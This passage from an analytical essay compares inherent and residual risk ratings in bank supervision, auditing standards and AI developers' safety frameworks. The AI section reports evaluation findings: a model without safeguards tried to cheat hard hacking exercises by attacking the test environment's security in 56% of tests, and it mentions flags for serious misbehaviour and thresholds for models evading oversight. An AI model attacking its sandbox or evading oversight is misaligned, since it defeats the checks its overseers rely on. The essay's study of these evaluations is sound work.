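A smaller case from 2026 looks more like the failure that defenders describe. Willkie's *OCC orders NY-based bank to improve AML compliance controls* (2026) reports that payment activity at Community Federal Savings Bank, including cross-border payments, had grown significantly since 2020, and that the OCC faulted the bank's controls. American Banker's *Sponsor bank for Wise, Crypto.com told to fix AML program* reports that the bank's internal auditor missed the weaknesses and did not direct audit work to the high-risk areas. An inherent rating that rose with payment volume would have pointed to those areas, but the auditor would still have had to act on it.

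Enforcement cases probably make separate ratings look worse than they are, because a bank that uses them to find a bad control and quietly fixes it has nothing to be fined for. Still, the lack of an inherent rating wasn't clearly the cause of the trouble in any of these three cases, and in two of them people already knew enough to start asking questions.

### Inherent ratings that flatter the controls

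A manager can also exploit the pair of ratings. Ten recorded losses a year are consistent with an inherent figure of either 100 or 1,000, so choosing the higher figure raises the claimed effectiveness of the controls from 90% to 99%. This makes the manager look more capable and may help with the next budget. Ehrlich suspects that executives enjoy this kind of undeserved credit.

If someone reports 1,000 potential losses and ten actual ones, they are claiming that the control stopped about 990, and an overseer can ask to see the records. If the log shows only 90 blocked payments, the inherent figure of 1,000 is probably too high. This test works for controls that block things and keep records, but not for controls that deter people from trying. The log may also include harmless payments that the control blocked by mistake, which would inflate the count.

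Managers also have less reason to inflate an inherent rating when a high one has consequences, such as monthly tests, visits from internal audit and a decision by a board committee. But they then have a reason to understate it. B's unit could report 20 potential losses and a control that stops half of them, and its figures would then match A's. Nobody would suspect over-crediting, because the unit had claimed so little for its control.

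The unit should not make the final decision on the inherent rating, whichever way its incentives run. The Basel Committee wants the separate risk function to form its own view of the unit's material risks and of how well the key controls work, and to provide evidence that it has challenged the unit. That only helps if the function is free to change the rating. The function also needs a scale that can distinguish one activity from another, because if every activity in the bank is rated "high", the rating cannot help anyone choose which control to test.

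### When nothing has gone wrong

A separate rating of inherent risk also gives some protection against taking an absence of losses as proof that the controls work, because a year without losses looks odd where inherent risk is high. If B reports no losses, either its control is better than anyone believed, the estimate of 1,000 is wrong, or losses are going undetected. An overseer with only the residual rating would have no reason to ask which. At TD Bank, the last explanation would have been the right one for cheques, since a system that does not monitor them cannot raise an alert about them.

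The OCC warns its examiners that if a bank relaxes its lending standards while the economy is strong, credit risk may be increasing even though losses are still low.

American bank supervisors debated a version of the same question for much of 2026. They use a system called CAMELS to rate each bank from 1 (best) to 5 overall and on six components, including management. In May the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council, or FFIEC (2026), which coordinates the supervisory agencies, proposed that weak risk management should generally lead to a management rating of 3 or worse only if it resulted in "material financial risk". Unreliable reporting, a failure to safeguard assets or significant breaches of the law could still lead to a bad rating. The FFIEC also proposed to stop counting how management responds to recommendations from auditors and supervisors.

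The FFIEC had some reason to act. It wanted severe ratings to reflect severe risks, and the agencies' analysis of ratings from 2000 to 2025 suggested that the management component had influenced the overall rating more than any other.

How much this matters for over-crediting controls depends on what "material financial risk" means. Suppose an examiner finds that B's control has stopped working for some customers, but losses have not yet risen. If the phrase covers the losses B would suffer once somebody exploited the fault, the examiner can lower the bank's rating at once. If it covers only damage already in the accounts, the examiner has to wait for losses to appear, and until then their absence counts in the control's favour.

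The FFIEC's wording for the overall rating lists "observable deterioration" and material financial risk as alternatives, which suggests that the risk can exist before the damage does. But the FFIEC didn't define material financial risk, and Campbell (2026), in *Undefined 'material financial risk' in CAMELS rule draws fire*, reports that banks, credit unions and supervisors all complained about the ambiguity.

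Clifford Rossi, in *Proposed CAMELS changes would ignore time-tested warning signs*, argues that weak controls and governance come before a bank's troubles, and that the proposed changes would give some banks better ratings than they deserve. He cites official reviews of the failures of Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank, which found serious weaknesses in risk management. He would make risk management its own component of the rating, based on measures such as the number and severity of supervisory warnings and the turnover of senior risk staff. His examples are all banks that got into trouble, so they do not show how many banks with equally weak controls never did. But his proposal has the same logic as a separate inherent rating, since it would keep the assessment of controls separate from the results.

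On 4 December 2026 the FFIEC announced its final revisions and recommended that the agencies adopt them. It kept the rating system's basic structure and the emphasis on factors that materially affect a bank's condition, but did not say in the announcement whether it had kept the threshold for management ratings. Newsroom America's *OCC Comptroller Gould Backs FFIEC Revisions to CAMELS Rating System* (2026) reports that the OCC expects to issue its own proposal shortly and that its examiners will keep using the old ratings at national banks until it adopts new ones.

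The OCC has already moved in this direction elsewhere. When it issued a joint rule on supervisory warnings earlier in 2026, the head of the OCC (2026) said it was critical to put material financial risks and substantive legal violations ahead of concerns about policies, process and documentation. This approach has some merit because a documented control may not be running, as the assessors who scored 30 AI security controls discovered, and an examiner cannot tell whether a procedure works just by reading it. The danger is that examiners will stop reading the paperwork without checking the controls in some other way.

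### Independent testing

The most damaging objection to the defenders' argument is that the control score is usually the unit's own opinion. If B's unit scores its control at 99%, an inherent rating beside that score does not verify it, but it can show how many extra losses an error in the score would mean. If both controls are nine percentage points less effective than claimed, A has fewer than two extra losses a year and B has 90. The bank therefore has far more reason to get an independent check on B's score.

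B's control also needs a much larger test than A's. Suppose testers feed 100 deliberately faulty cases to each control. A's control stops 50, so its true effectiveness is very likely between 40% and 60%, which means eight to 12 losses a year. B's control misses one, so its true miss rate could be as high as about 5.4%, or 54 losses a year, although the unit reports ten. With 1,000 cases and ten misses, the range for B narrows to between about five and 18 losses a year. If a bank split its tests evenly between the two activities, its estimate of residual risk would be fairly precise for A but very imprecise for B.

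The test cases have to come from the whole activity. If B's control stops 99% of the faults it checks for but covers only 60% of the transactions, its overall effectiveness is 0.99 × 0.60, or about 59%, and B would have 406 losses a year. A tester who drew samples from the control's own records would still report 99%. TD Bank did not monitor cheques, so a sample of its monitored transactions would not have included any.

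Who does the testing matters, but independence alone is not enough. TD had independent testing, and FinCEN found that it failed to identify material gaps. Supervisors seem to have concluded that risk assessment and testing have to improve together. An OCC order that a Texas bank accepted in June 2026 requires both a comprehensive risk assessment and enhanced independent testing, according to Orrick's *Texas bank consents to OCC BSA/AML order* (2026). The OCC (2024) also required a third-party assessment of TD's programme and capped the bank's assets.

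Testers and banks also need to agree in advance on what counts as evidence. Scott (2026), in *In the CAMELS system, the problem is measurement, not management*, wants regulators and the industry to develop shared evidence protocols and metrics for judging bank management, and control scores need them too. The Basel Committee also suggests comparing recorded losses with the self-assessments, an inexpensive check that one bank in its 2014 review used. This would expose an inflated score for controls on faulty payments within months, but it would do little for money laundering, where the bank may never see the loss.

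Finally, a failed or missing test needs to have a consequence. For example, the bank could give a control no credit until someone independent has tested it, and withdraw the credit if the next test is late. A's residual rating would then return from ten losses to the inherent 20, which the bank might well tolerate for a few weeks. B's would return to 1,000 and exceed almost any limit the board had set. Zero credit is too harsh as an estimate, because a control that has run for years is seldom worthless, and a bank could reasonably give partial credit instead. But the zero-credit rule gives the inherent rating a definite use, because the bank must report it when it cannot show that its controls work.

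## What happened when auditors rated the two risks separately

Auditors already follow a rule much like this one. If they have not tested a company's controls, they must assume the controls stop nothing. They have also treated inherent risk as a separate quantity since the 1980s, so researchers have had time to study how auditors use it.

### The audit risk formula

An auditor gives an opinion on whether a company's financial statements are free of material misstatement, meaning error or fraud large enough to matter to the people who rely on them. The usual formula for the risk of a wrong opinion is:

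audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Auditors apply it to one assertion at a time. An assertion is a claim that the accounts make, such as that the inventory exists or that it is worth the stated amount. In the PCAOB's *AS 1101* (2010), the regulator of US public-company audits defines the four terms roughly as follows:

- Audit risk is the risk that the auditor gives an inappropriate opinion on statements that contain a material misstatement.
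- Inherent risk is an assertion's susceptibility to a material misstatement before the auditor considers any related controls.
- Control risk is the risk that the company's controls will not prevent or detect such a misstatement in time.
- Detection risk is the risk that the auditor's own procedures will miss a misstatement that is there.

Control risk corresponds to 1 − e in the earlier formula, the share of the inherent risk that gets past the controls. Inherent risk times control risk is therefore what a bank would call residual risk and auditors call the "risk of material misstatement". Detection risk has no counterpart in a bank's self-assessment. Auditors can lower it by testing more, but they can only estimate the other two factors.

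Suppose the auditor wants audit risk to be 5% and puts control risk at 0.5. With inherent risk at 1, the allowed detection risk is 0.05 ÷ (1 × 0.5), or 10%. With inherent risk at 0.5, it is 20%. If a material misstatement would affect 3% of the items in an account, the auditor needs a random sample of 76 items to have a 90% chance of picking at least one misstated item, but only 53 for an 80% chance. Halving the inherent risk rating therefore cuts the sample by about 30%.

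### Setting inherent risk at the maximum

American auditors at first left inherent risk out of the formula. Leslie (1984), in *An Analysis of the Audit Framework Focusing on Inherent Risk*, recounts that the US standard SAS 39 fixed it at 1 because it was hard and potentially costly to quantify, although the drafters thought the true figure was substantially lower. A later standard, SAS 47, let auditors use a lower figure but instructed them to assume the maximum if evaluating inherent risk would take more effort than it saved in testing.

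An auditor who cannot estimate inherent risk can set it at 1 and test 76 items instead of 53, which avoids the dispute about whether anyone can know what a risk would be without its controls. The danger is that auditors will rate inherent risk too low, because a lower rating saves money. According to Leslie, some members of the task force on audit risk feared that auditors under competitive pressure would "fall back" on inherent risk as an excuse to do less work. He shared the worry but still thought that auditors had to consider inherent risk.

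He also showed that setting inherent risk at the maximum can be less cautious than it looks. Suppose 7,500 of 10,000 audited companies would have a material misstatement without controls, control risk is 0.3 and detection risk is 0.1. The controls miss 2,250 of the misstatements, and the auditors miss 225 of those. The formula gives an audit risk of 2.25%, or 3% with inherent risk at the maximum. But someone reading accounts that passed an audit wants to know how often such accounts are wrong. Leslie adds the 225 to the 2,500 companies that never had a misstatement, so 225 out of 2,725 are wrong, or 8.3%.

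His calculation leaves out the 5,250 companies whose own controls caught the misstatement. If they corrected their accounts and passed too, 225 of the 7,975 sets of accounts that passed would be wrong, or 2.8%, and the formula looks about right. The objection is much stronger where controls catch nothing. The auditors would then pass 3,250 sets of accounts, of which 750, or 23%, would be wrong. The formula with inherent risk at the maximum gives only 10%. When misstatements are likely and controls are poor, a clean test result is weaker evidence than the formula implies.

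### Counting the same control twice

Multiplying the ratings assumes that they are independent. Cushing and Loebbecke, two accounting researchers whose 1983 critique Leslie quotes and answers, doubted that they are. In *Research Summary 2*, Messier and Austen (2000) trace the difficulty to controls that prevent misstatements from arising, an effect the formula does not formally capture. For example, a locked storeroom stops thefts that would have made the inventory figure wrong, and a strict approval process may deter a manager from attempting fraud. An auditor who looks at the company's clean record can easily mistake the effect of those controls for low inherent risk.

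This mistake can double the audit risk. Suppose the true inherent risk is 0.8 and the controls halve it, leaving 0.4. A 5% target for audit risk then allows a detection risk of 12.5%. An auditor who knows that the controls are good rates inherent risk at 0.4 because of them, then rates control risk at 0.5 for the same reason. The product is now 0.2, which seems to allow a detection risk of 25%. The auditor tests 46 items instead of 69, and the actual audit risk is 0.4 × 0.25, or 10%, twice the target. A reviewer would not see the error in the finished ratings, since each looks reasonable on its own.

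Cushing and Loebbecke suggested defining inherent risk as conditional on the quality of the controls. Leslie preferred to sort the controls by what they do. The auditor first considers inherent risk and preventive controls together to judge how likely a misstatement is to arise, then accounts for detective controls separately, so each control counts only once. But the starting figure then already includes the effect of preventive controls, so it cannot show how much the company depends on them.

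Leslie also rejected the idea that weak controls imply high inherent risk. He compared a financial firm that holds billions of dollars in securities with a firm that makes concrete supports weighing at least two tons each. If the financial firm left its securities on office tables, they would soon disappear. The concrete firm has weak controls against theft, but its inherent risk of theft is low because the supports are so heavy, and a fence and guard dogs would be a waste of money.

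The ranking reverses for the assertion that the items are valued correctly. Anyone can look up the price of the securities, but the concrete contains special steel that the firm buys by the kilogram in German marks, so its value is complicated to calculate. A single inherent risk rating for the whole inventory would hide this reversal.

Inherent risk can also affect how well a control works. In the Journal of Accountancy's *Research Summary 1* (2000), Dusenbury, Reimers and Wheeler imagine two firms with identical controls, one of them inherently riskier. They argue that the auditor should assign the riskier firm a higher control risk, because the same controls are more likely to let a material misstatement through there. For example, a clerk who can investigate 50 unusual entries a month may catch nearly all of them at a firm that produces 40, but only a small share at a firm that produces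 400. The value of e therefore depends on the setting as well as the control, so an overseer cannot assume that a value measured in one activity applies to another.

### How auditors' ratings behaved

Messier and Austen asked 124 senior auditors and managers to rate both risks in eight cases, which varied in four inherent risk factors and in the results of control tests. The two ratings rose and fell together. The researchers concluded that auditors know the risks are dependent and allow for it. But auditors who counted good controls twice would produce the same correlation, so the result doesn't show that the ratings were right.

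Dusenbury and colleagues gave cases to auditors whose firms assessed each risk separately. They found that one fact about a client could affect several ratings. Aggressive management, for example, could raise both inherent and control risk. This seems reasonable, since a manager who wants flattering figures may also override the controls. The auditors also considered their earlier ratings when making later ones. The researchers inferred that auditors need not automatically set inherent risk at the maximum to guard against dependence between the two risks. Their summary is better evidence that the auditors adjusted their ratings in the right direction than that they adjusted them by the right amount.

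Results from real audit files are less consistent. Blay, Kizirian and Sneathen (2008), in *Evidential Effort And Risk Assessment In Auditing*, examined 78 audits from one office of a Big Four accounting firm and found a correlation of 0.75 between the two ratings for revenue. William Waller's 1993 study found no significant association in about 5,000 ratings from 215 audits by KPMG Peat Marwick, which covered customers' debts, inventory and debts to suppliers. Blay, Kizirian and Sneathen nevertheless describe their result as consistent with Waller's.

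Waller's result is weak evidence that the ratings were independent. The auditors had set control risk at the maximum in most cases, probably to avoid the cost of testing controls, so that rating hardly varied and could not have correlated strongly with the other one.

In *Inherent risk and indicative factors* (1998), Shailer, Wade and colleagues studied senior auditors at large firms in Sydney, Kuala Lumpur and Auckland and found that a third assessed the two risks jointly. Participants also confused some control factors with inherent risk, which can lead to double counting.

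Waller's files also recorded whether the auditor had found a misstatement above a set size, so he could test whether accounts with higher inherent ratings had more of them. Few banks could run this test on their own ratings. After allowing for control and detection risk, Waller found that higher-rated accounts did have more misstatements, but the relationship was weak across all assertions. It was considerably stronger for the most important assertion in each account. Auditors typically gave every assertion in an account the same rating, and Waller's results are consistent with auditors thinking hard about the main assertion and copying its rating to the rest.

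This is some of the best evidence that an inherent rating can be informative, at least when the assessor has thought about it. It also suggests that assessors who are asked for many separate ratings may copy a lot of them.

**What a merged rating loses.** Blay and colleagues also tested whether one combined rating would have served as well as two. The firm rated each risk low, medium or high. The researchers scored these 1, 2 and 3 and multiplied them. A merged score of 3 could therefore mean high inherent risk with low control risk, or the reverse. They then compared the scores with how the auditors had planned their work on revenue:

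- Where inherent risk was higher, auditors sought more independent evidence, such as a confirmation that came straight from a bank. The merged score did not predict this.
- Where control risk was higher, auditors spent a larger share of their hours on revenue.
- For the timing of the work, the merged score did about as well as the separate ratings.

In the article's tables, a statistical model with both ratings explains 36% of the variation in the independence of the evidence, compared with 30% for a model with the merged score. For variation in hours, the figures are 67% with both ratings and 64% with the merged score. These differences are modest, and their size is uncertain because the article's text and tables give different figures. The study covers only what auditors did, so it cannot show whether separate ratings helped them find more misstatements.

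### Why separate ratings became compulsory

The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), whose standards many countries adopt, used to let auditors rate inherent and control risk separately or give one combined rating. In its *Proposed International Standard on Auditing 315 (Revised)* (2018), the IAASB proposed requiring separate ratings. Another of its standards already required auditors to consider the two risks separately when deciding what to test, and a combined rating did not fit that requirement well. The board said it made this decision "on balance". It had already made the same change in ISA 540 (Revised), its standard on accounting estimates.

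The UK's audit regulator, the FRC, gave a reason closer to the double-counting problem. Some auditors found it hard to keep their general knowledge of a company's controls out of the inherent rating. They might then assume that the controls worked, rate the risk of misstatement too low and test too little. The FRC thought that separate assessments would address this. They may help, but auditors still know about the controls when they rate inherent risk.

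The new standard is stricter about control risk. The IAASB's *ISA 315 (Revised 2019) First-Time Implementation Guide* (2022) explains that if the auditor does not plan to test whether controls work, control risk is at its maximum and the risk of material misstatement equals the inherent risk. Suppose inherent risk is 0.5 and the controls look excellent on paper. If tests support a control risk of 0.2, a 5% target for audit risk allows a detection risk of 50%. Without tests, control risk stays at 1 and the allowed detection risk is 10%. The auditor can choose whichever approach costs less, but must gather evidence either way.

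The standard also asks auditors to place each inherent risk on a spectrum from lower to higher. They treat risks near the top as "significant risks", whatever controls exist, and must then examine the design of the related controls and check that the company has put them in place. A good control cannot take a risk off the list, and defenders of the inherent rating want the same rule for banks. Because any risk assessment can be wrong, auditors must do some testing of their own on every material class of transactions or balance, even if they rated the risk as low.

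Some auditors objected, though seldom for the reasons critics give in banking. PwC (2018) considered a separate rating of control risk unnecessary in an ordinary audit of accounts, though it did not object to a separate rating of inherent risk. It argued that once auditors have rated inherent risk, they need only decide how far to rely on controls and then test the ones they rely on. It called this "planned controls reliance". PwC also warned that the draft as a whole was complex, might make practice less consistent and could force firms to change their methods and software for little clear benefit.

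PwC's alternative is close to the rule the IAASB adopted, because the auditor gives no credit for untested controls under either. The main difference is whether they must also record a rating.

Australian respondents supported assessing inherent and control risk separately and setting control risk at the maximum when controls are untested, according to *Basis for Conclusions ASA 315* (2020) from Australia's auditing standards board, the AUASB. But in its submission to the IAASB, the AUASB reported that many respondents found the draft's use of "risks of material misstatement" both before and after the two assessments confusing.

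The IAASB's *Podporný materiál pre závery* (2019), the Slovak edition of its explanatory document, records that the IAASB received comments from 72 respondents and that 15 of its 18 members voted for the final standard. The standard applies to accounting periods that began on or after 15 December 2021.

US rules now look similar. For public companies, the PCAOB defines the two risks separately and requires auditors to test controls before relying on them to set control risk below the maximum. For most other audits, the US Auditing Standards Board based SAS 145 on ISA 315, as TSCPA's *Enhanced Auditor Guidance for Identifying and Assessing the Risk of Material Misstatement* explains. Fieldguide, an audit software vendor, notes that SAS 145 also requires auditors who don't test controls to leave control risk at the maximum.

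### Whether audits have improved

It is too early to say. In its *Post-Implementation Review of ISA 315 (Revised 2019)*, the IAASB is examining whether the standard has achieved its purpose. It aims to finish in the first quarter of 2028, according to its updated work plan (IAASB, 2026).

The standard on accounting estimates, where the IAASB first required separate ratings, has a longer record. In June 2026 the International Forum of Independent Audit Regulators (IFIAR) said the standard had made risk assessment clearer, but that significant challenges remained in applying it, according to RAB's *IFIAR issues a statement* (2026), a notice from the Swiss audit regulator. That is a favourable opinion from regulators who see many audits. But the standard changed several things at once, so the separate ratings may not explain the improvement, and clearer assessments need not mean fewer missed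 misstatements.

Inspection results show no general improvement. IFIAR's 2025 survey found that the number of inspected audits of listed companies and similar entities with at least one finding had been rising since 2022, after years of gradual decline. The survey counts all kinds of faults, and a more demanding standard gives inspectors more to find, so the rise can't be blamed on separate ratings. A useful test would compare similar audits with separate and combined ratings and count the misstatements missed in each group. The IAASB made separate ratings compulsory without such evidence.

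### What carries over to other fields

The rule on untested controls is the easiest part to copy, and a bank could apply it to any control, including an output filter. Auditors can also rate inherent risk without imagining a company that has no controls. Under ISA 315, they look at features that make misstatement more likely: complexity, subjectivity, change, uncertainty, and openness to bias or fraud. For the customer-service model, the bank could count its loan products, see how often their terms change and check how many customers' questions call for judgement. The bank can observe all of these today, and they would help it rank one service against another, though they would not give a number of errors a year. To reduce double counting, the bank could have someone rate these features before seeing a list of the safeguards.

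Other parts depend on conditions that hold for auditors but not for many overseers. Auditors work on thousands of similar accounts and find misstatements often enough for Waller to compare ratings with results. Nobody can make that comparison for a rare and severe event. The formula also treats control risk as a fixed share, which poorly describes fraudsters who adapt to a control or an AI system that acts on its own safeguards.

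Auditing and AI oversight differ most in detection risk. Auditors run their tests before signing the opinion, so the company can correct a misstatement before investors rely on the audited accounts. If the overseer of the customer-service model assumes the worst about inherent risk and reads more of its replies, most of the errors the overseer finds will already have reached customers. Reading the replies before they go out would prevent harm, but the overseer would then be doing the employee's job of human review and would become another control that somebody needs to test.

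Before launch, the overseer is more like the auditor and can insist on more test questions and withhold approval until the bank fixes the errors they reveal. Once the service is running, an overseer who sets inherent risk at the maximum can demand stronger safeguards, restrict the service or shut it down. Each of these burdens the bank far more than 23 extra items in a sample, so the maximum is much harder to use as a default.

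## How AI developers rate a model before and after safeguards

AI developers can test a model with its safeguards switched off, an option that banks and auditors mostly lack. A developer can take a copy of the model, remove its refusals and filters, and give it dangerous tasks in a closed test environment. If this amounts to observing the risk without its controls, the critics' main objection to inherent ratings fails for AI.

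OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a test in which the company gave its models very hard hacking exercises in a simulated environment, where they could cheat by attacking the security systems around the exercise. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without the safeguards of the public version, tried this in 56% of the tests, and its successor, Astra, never did. Few banks could produce a comparable figure for fraud. But an inherent risk rating also has to reflect how often such a situation would arise and how much harm would follow, and for those estimates the developer relies on judgement nearly as much as a bank does.

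### Google's five steps

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*, which covers Google DeepMind's advanced models, is the AI document that most resembles a bank's self-assessment. Version 3.1, from April 2026, sets out five steps and uses the terms "inherent risk" and "residual risk".

The first step is to identify risks. Google currently considers four areas: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and a combined area for AI research and misalignment (a model acting against its developer's intentions). For each area, it writes scenarios of how a model could contribute to serious harm.

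The second step is the inherent risk assessment. Google compares the model's abilities with capability thresholds, the levels at which Google says a model could cause serious harm without safeguards. "Critical" levels concern severe harm. In version 3.1, Google added lower "tracked" levels for harm that is significant but not severe. So far, these cover only weapons of mass destruction and a model's ability to evade oversight. Testers give the model tools and extra computing power to approximate what other people might build with it. They also set an alert threshold a little below each critical level, in case a model crosses the critical level before the next full test.

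Google then applies safeguards, which it calls mitigations. Some, such as safety training, monitoring and closing accounts, restrict what users can get from the model. Others protect the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, because anyone who has the weights can run the model without Google.

In the fourth step, the residual risk assessment, Google tests the safeguards and estimates how likely someone is to get round them. If the model has reached a critical level, Google also requires a safety case, which is a written argument, backed by evidence, that the model is safe enough for the proposed use. In the fifth step, an internal body decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

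If a model is below every threshold, Google accepts it after the second step without a residual assessment, reasoning that the model should lack the abilities needed to contribute much to serious harm. A model above a threshold needs a residual assessment however good its safeguards look. Auditors treat "significant risks" in much the same way.

For misuse, Google requires an acceptable residual rating only before it releases a model outside the company. It considers background checks and access restrictions sufficient protection against misuse by its own staff. The thresholds for AI research and misalignment also cover high-risk internal uses, such as building the company's security systems.

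### Skipping the capability test

A footnote lets Google omit the second step for low-risk external releases, such as those to a small number of trusted testers. Google can do this only if the responsible body would find the residual risk acceptable even if the model had reached a threshold.

This reverses the usual order, because Google judges the residual risk without knowing the inherent risk. Google allows for this by assuming that the model is dangerous. Suppose it gives a new model to 50 researchers whose identities it has checked. It then asks whether those researchers, using monitored accounts, could do serious harm with the model. An auditor who sets inherent risk at the maximum reasons the same way.

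Unlike the auditor's maximum, a capability threshold has no upper limit. A model counts as having reached the cyber threshold whether it barely meets it or far exceeds it, and safeguards that are enough in the first case might not be in the second. Google also would not know how much it was relying on the small number of users to limit the risk. If someone stole a researcher's account, the company would have to respond without having measured what the thief could do with the model. A general release would no longer qualify for the exception, so Google would have to run the test before releasing the model to the public.

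### Weakly protected rivals as a reason to accept risk

When Google decides whether a residual risk is acceptable, it may consider what other companies offer. If an equally capable public model has few safeguards, Google reasons that its own release probably adds little risk. For similar reasons, it can also recommend less security for a model's weights.

Suppose 100 people a year would try to use a model for a serious cyberattack, and Google's safeguards would stop 90 of them. By the formula, ten remain. But if a rival's model would help all 100, those ten could have used it instead, so Google's release adds almost no harm. A release without safeguards would also add almost none, so measuring added harm does not show whether the safeguards work. If the rival later fixed or withdrew its model, ten people would succeed using Google's model with the safeguards, and 100 would succeed without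 them.

Two developers could also each say that their own release adds little risk because the other's model is already available, while the total risk stays high. Google acknowledges part of this problem when it writes that some safeguards have much less social value unless the whole industry adopts them.

The comparison also breaks the rule that both ratings need the same unit. Google measures added harm against a world without generative AI when it sets its misuse thresholds, but it may use a world that already contains its rivals' models when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. A fall from "above the threshold" to "acceptable" might therefore be due to Google's safeguards or to a competitor's lack of them, and an overseer who attributes the whole fall to Google's safeguards could overestimate their effect.

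OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has a similar rule with tighter conditions. OpenAI may relax its safeguards only after rigorously confirming that a rival has released a comparably dangerous system without comparable protection. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. Google's framework lists no such conditions. The duty to announce seems the most useful to an overseer, who could then distinguish the risk that the safeguards remove from the risk that OpenAI accepts because of the rival's behaviour.

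### OpenAI's two scores and two reports

OpenAI once scored each model before and after mitigation, much as a bank scores its risks before and after controls. Its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) used a scale of low, medium, high and critical for both scores. The company planned to run the same tests on different versions of the model, including versions trained for misuse to show the worst known case. It could release a model only if the score after mitigation was medium or lower, and could develop it further only if that score was high or lower. The score before mitigation determined how closely OpenAI guarded the model against theft.

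Both scores came from tests, which was one advantage over a workshop's ratings. But running the same tests twice is a doubtful way to measure safeguards. A model that has learned to refuse the test questions will score low on them, even if a determined user could get it to answer. The tests also would not measure the effect of safeguards outside the model, such as closing an abuser's account.

In 2025 OpenAI replaced the two scores with two reports. The Capabilities Report covers what a model can do, and the Safeguards Report lists the ways serious harm could occur, the safeguards against each, the evidence that those safeguards work, and the risk that remains. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews both reports, assesses the residual risk and advises the company's leaders, who decide. The arrangement resembles the OCC's separate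 ratings for the quantity of risk and the quality of risk management.

OpenAI also dropped the levels "low" and "medium" because it did not use them in its work. Critics of bank ratings likewise object to scales that lead to no decision. Of the two remaining levels, "High" requires sufficient safeguards before a model's release, and "Critical" requires them during development too.

The new reports did not settle whether OpenAI spent enough time on the tests. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* notes that the update came after the company was reported to have greatly shortened its safety reviews. Johannes Heidecke, then responsible for preparedness at OpenAI, replied that automation had helped the company strike "a good balance".

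OpenAI's 2025 framework required it to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. The company expected to revise the framework before any model reached that level. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its Astra model had critical cyber abilities, and it paused internal work that did not meet stricter security rules, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Eleven days later, the company said it was rewriting the framework (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

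By 1 September OpenAI had concluded that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were sufficient for release. It released the model two days later. The capability finding delayed training and led to stronger safeguards. But OpenAI described the protections a Critical model needs in the same public post in which it declared that Astra had them, so outsiders could not examine the standard before the company applied it.

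**Three stages.** On 18 November the company published OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), explains that OpenAI now divides a model's life into three stages and relies on different safeguards in each:

| Stage | How people use the model | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Training and tests in an isolated environment | Isolation and monitoring |
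| Staff use | Ordinary work, with access to the internet and company code | Alignment training, automatic classifiers and monitoring |
| Public release | Individuals and organisations anywhere | Alignment training, automatic classifiers and later investigation |

A model can move to the next stage only after a safety review of both the model and its safeguards, the two subjects that OpenAI separated in 2025. One model can have three residual risks, one for each stage. When staff begin to use a model in their ordinary work, its abilities have not changed, but it is no longer isolated. OpenAI calls this step a large change in risk. An overseer who hears that a model's residual risk is low needs to know at which stage it was measured.

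### What European law requires

Article 9 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those that assess people's creditworthiness, to identify and evaluate foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse. The provider must then take measures until it can judge the residual risk acceptable, for each hazard and for the system as a whole. Article 9 does not require a separate rating of the risk without controls. The bank's customer-service model would probably fall outside this article unless it also assessed customers' creditworthiness.

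The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is closer to Google's approach. Developers can sign it to help show that they comply with the AI Act's rules for the most powerful models. Signatories define risk tiers by a model's capabilities, then decide whether the risk is acceptable. They must leave a margin for error in case tests understate a capability or someone evades or disables the safeguards. The code also provides for evaluators to use, where appropriate, the model version with the fewest safeguards.

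In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit the code and California's law, while keeping the Preparedness Framework as the foundation. The Frontier Governance Framework applies OpenAI's risk assessment to released models and to some internal models that might circumvent oversight.

### Ability is only part of risk

A test without safeguards measures how a model could help someone do harm. The risk also depends on how many people want to cause harm, how hard they try and how much damage each could do. Suppose one user in a million would attempt a serious cyberattack and, without safeguards, a tenth of the attempts would succeed. With 100 million users, the developer should expect 100 attempts, ten of them successful. With 5,000 users, it should expect 0.0005 successful attacks. The model's ability is the same in both cases, so its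 position relative to the threshold is also the same.

Google considers the size of a release and the record of attempted misuse in its residual assessment, along with the effectiveness of the safeguards. The difference between its inherent and residual ratings therefore reflects more than the safeguards. A release to a few people can be rated acceptable even with weak safeguards, and an overseer who sees only the two ratings may attribute the lower risk to the safeguards when it is due to the small number of users.

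Google says safeguards can be weaker if the data suggest that few people attempt the misuse in question. But as with chip cards, the existing safeguards may be deterring people, in which case weakening them would lead to more attempts.

Tests can measure risk more closely when the harm would come from the model's own behaviour, because no user has to intend it. GPT-5.6 Sol's 56% is a rate of harmful attempts as well as evidence of ability. But OpenAI had chosen the hardest tasks and told the model to develop ways of breaking into software, so the rate in ordinary work must be far lower. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports a simulation with a more typical sample of more than 54,000 tasks from the company's own programming work. Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor. A developer could reasonably start estimating inherent risk by combining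 such a rate with the number of tasks it expects users to set.

### Abilities that tests miss

A model that completes a dangerous task in a test has the ability to do it, but a model that fails may also have the ability. The testers may have prompted it badly or given it the wrong tools or too little time, or it may have refused. To reduce this problem, OpenAI tests a version that rarely refuses on safety grounds, with the best supporting software available. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound on what people might get the model to do later.

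Old tests can also become useless. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 100% on a benchmark of known software flaws, and that the company worried the model had seen some of the material in training. OpenAI built a new test from 20 more recent flaws, and during that test Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. OpenAI ran Astra with the access it gives vetted security specialists, because the default configuration would have hidden some of the model's ability.

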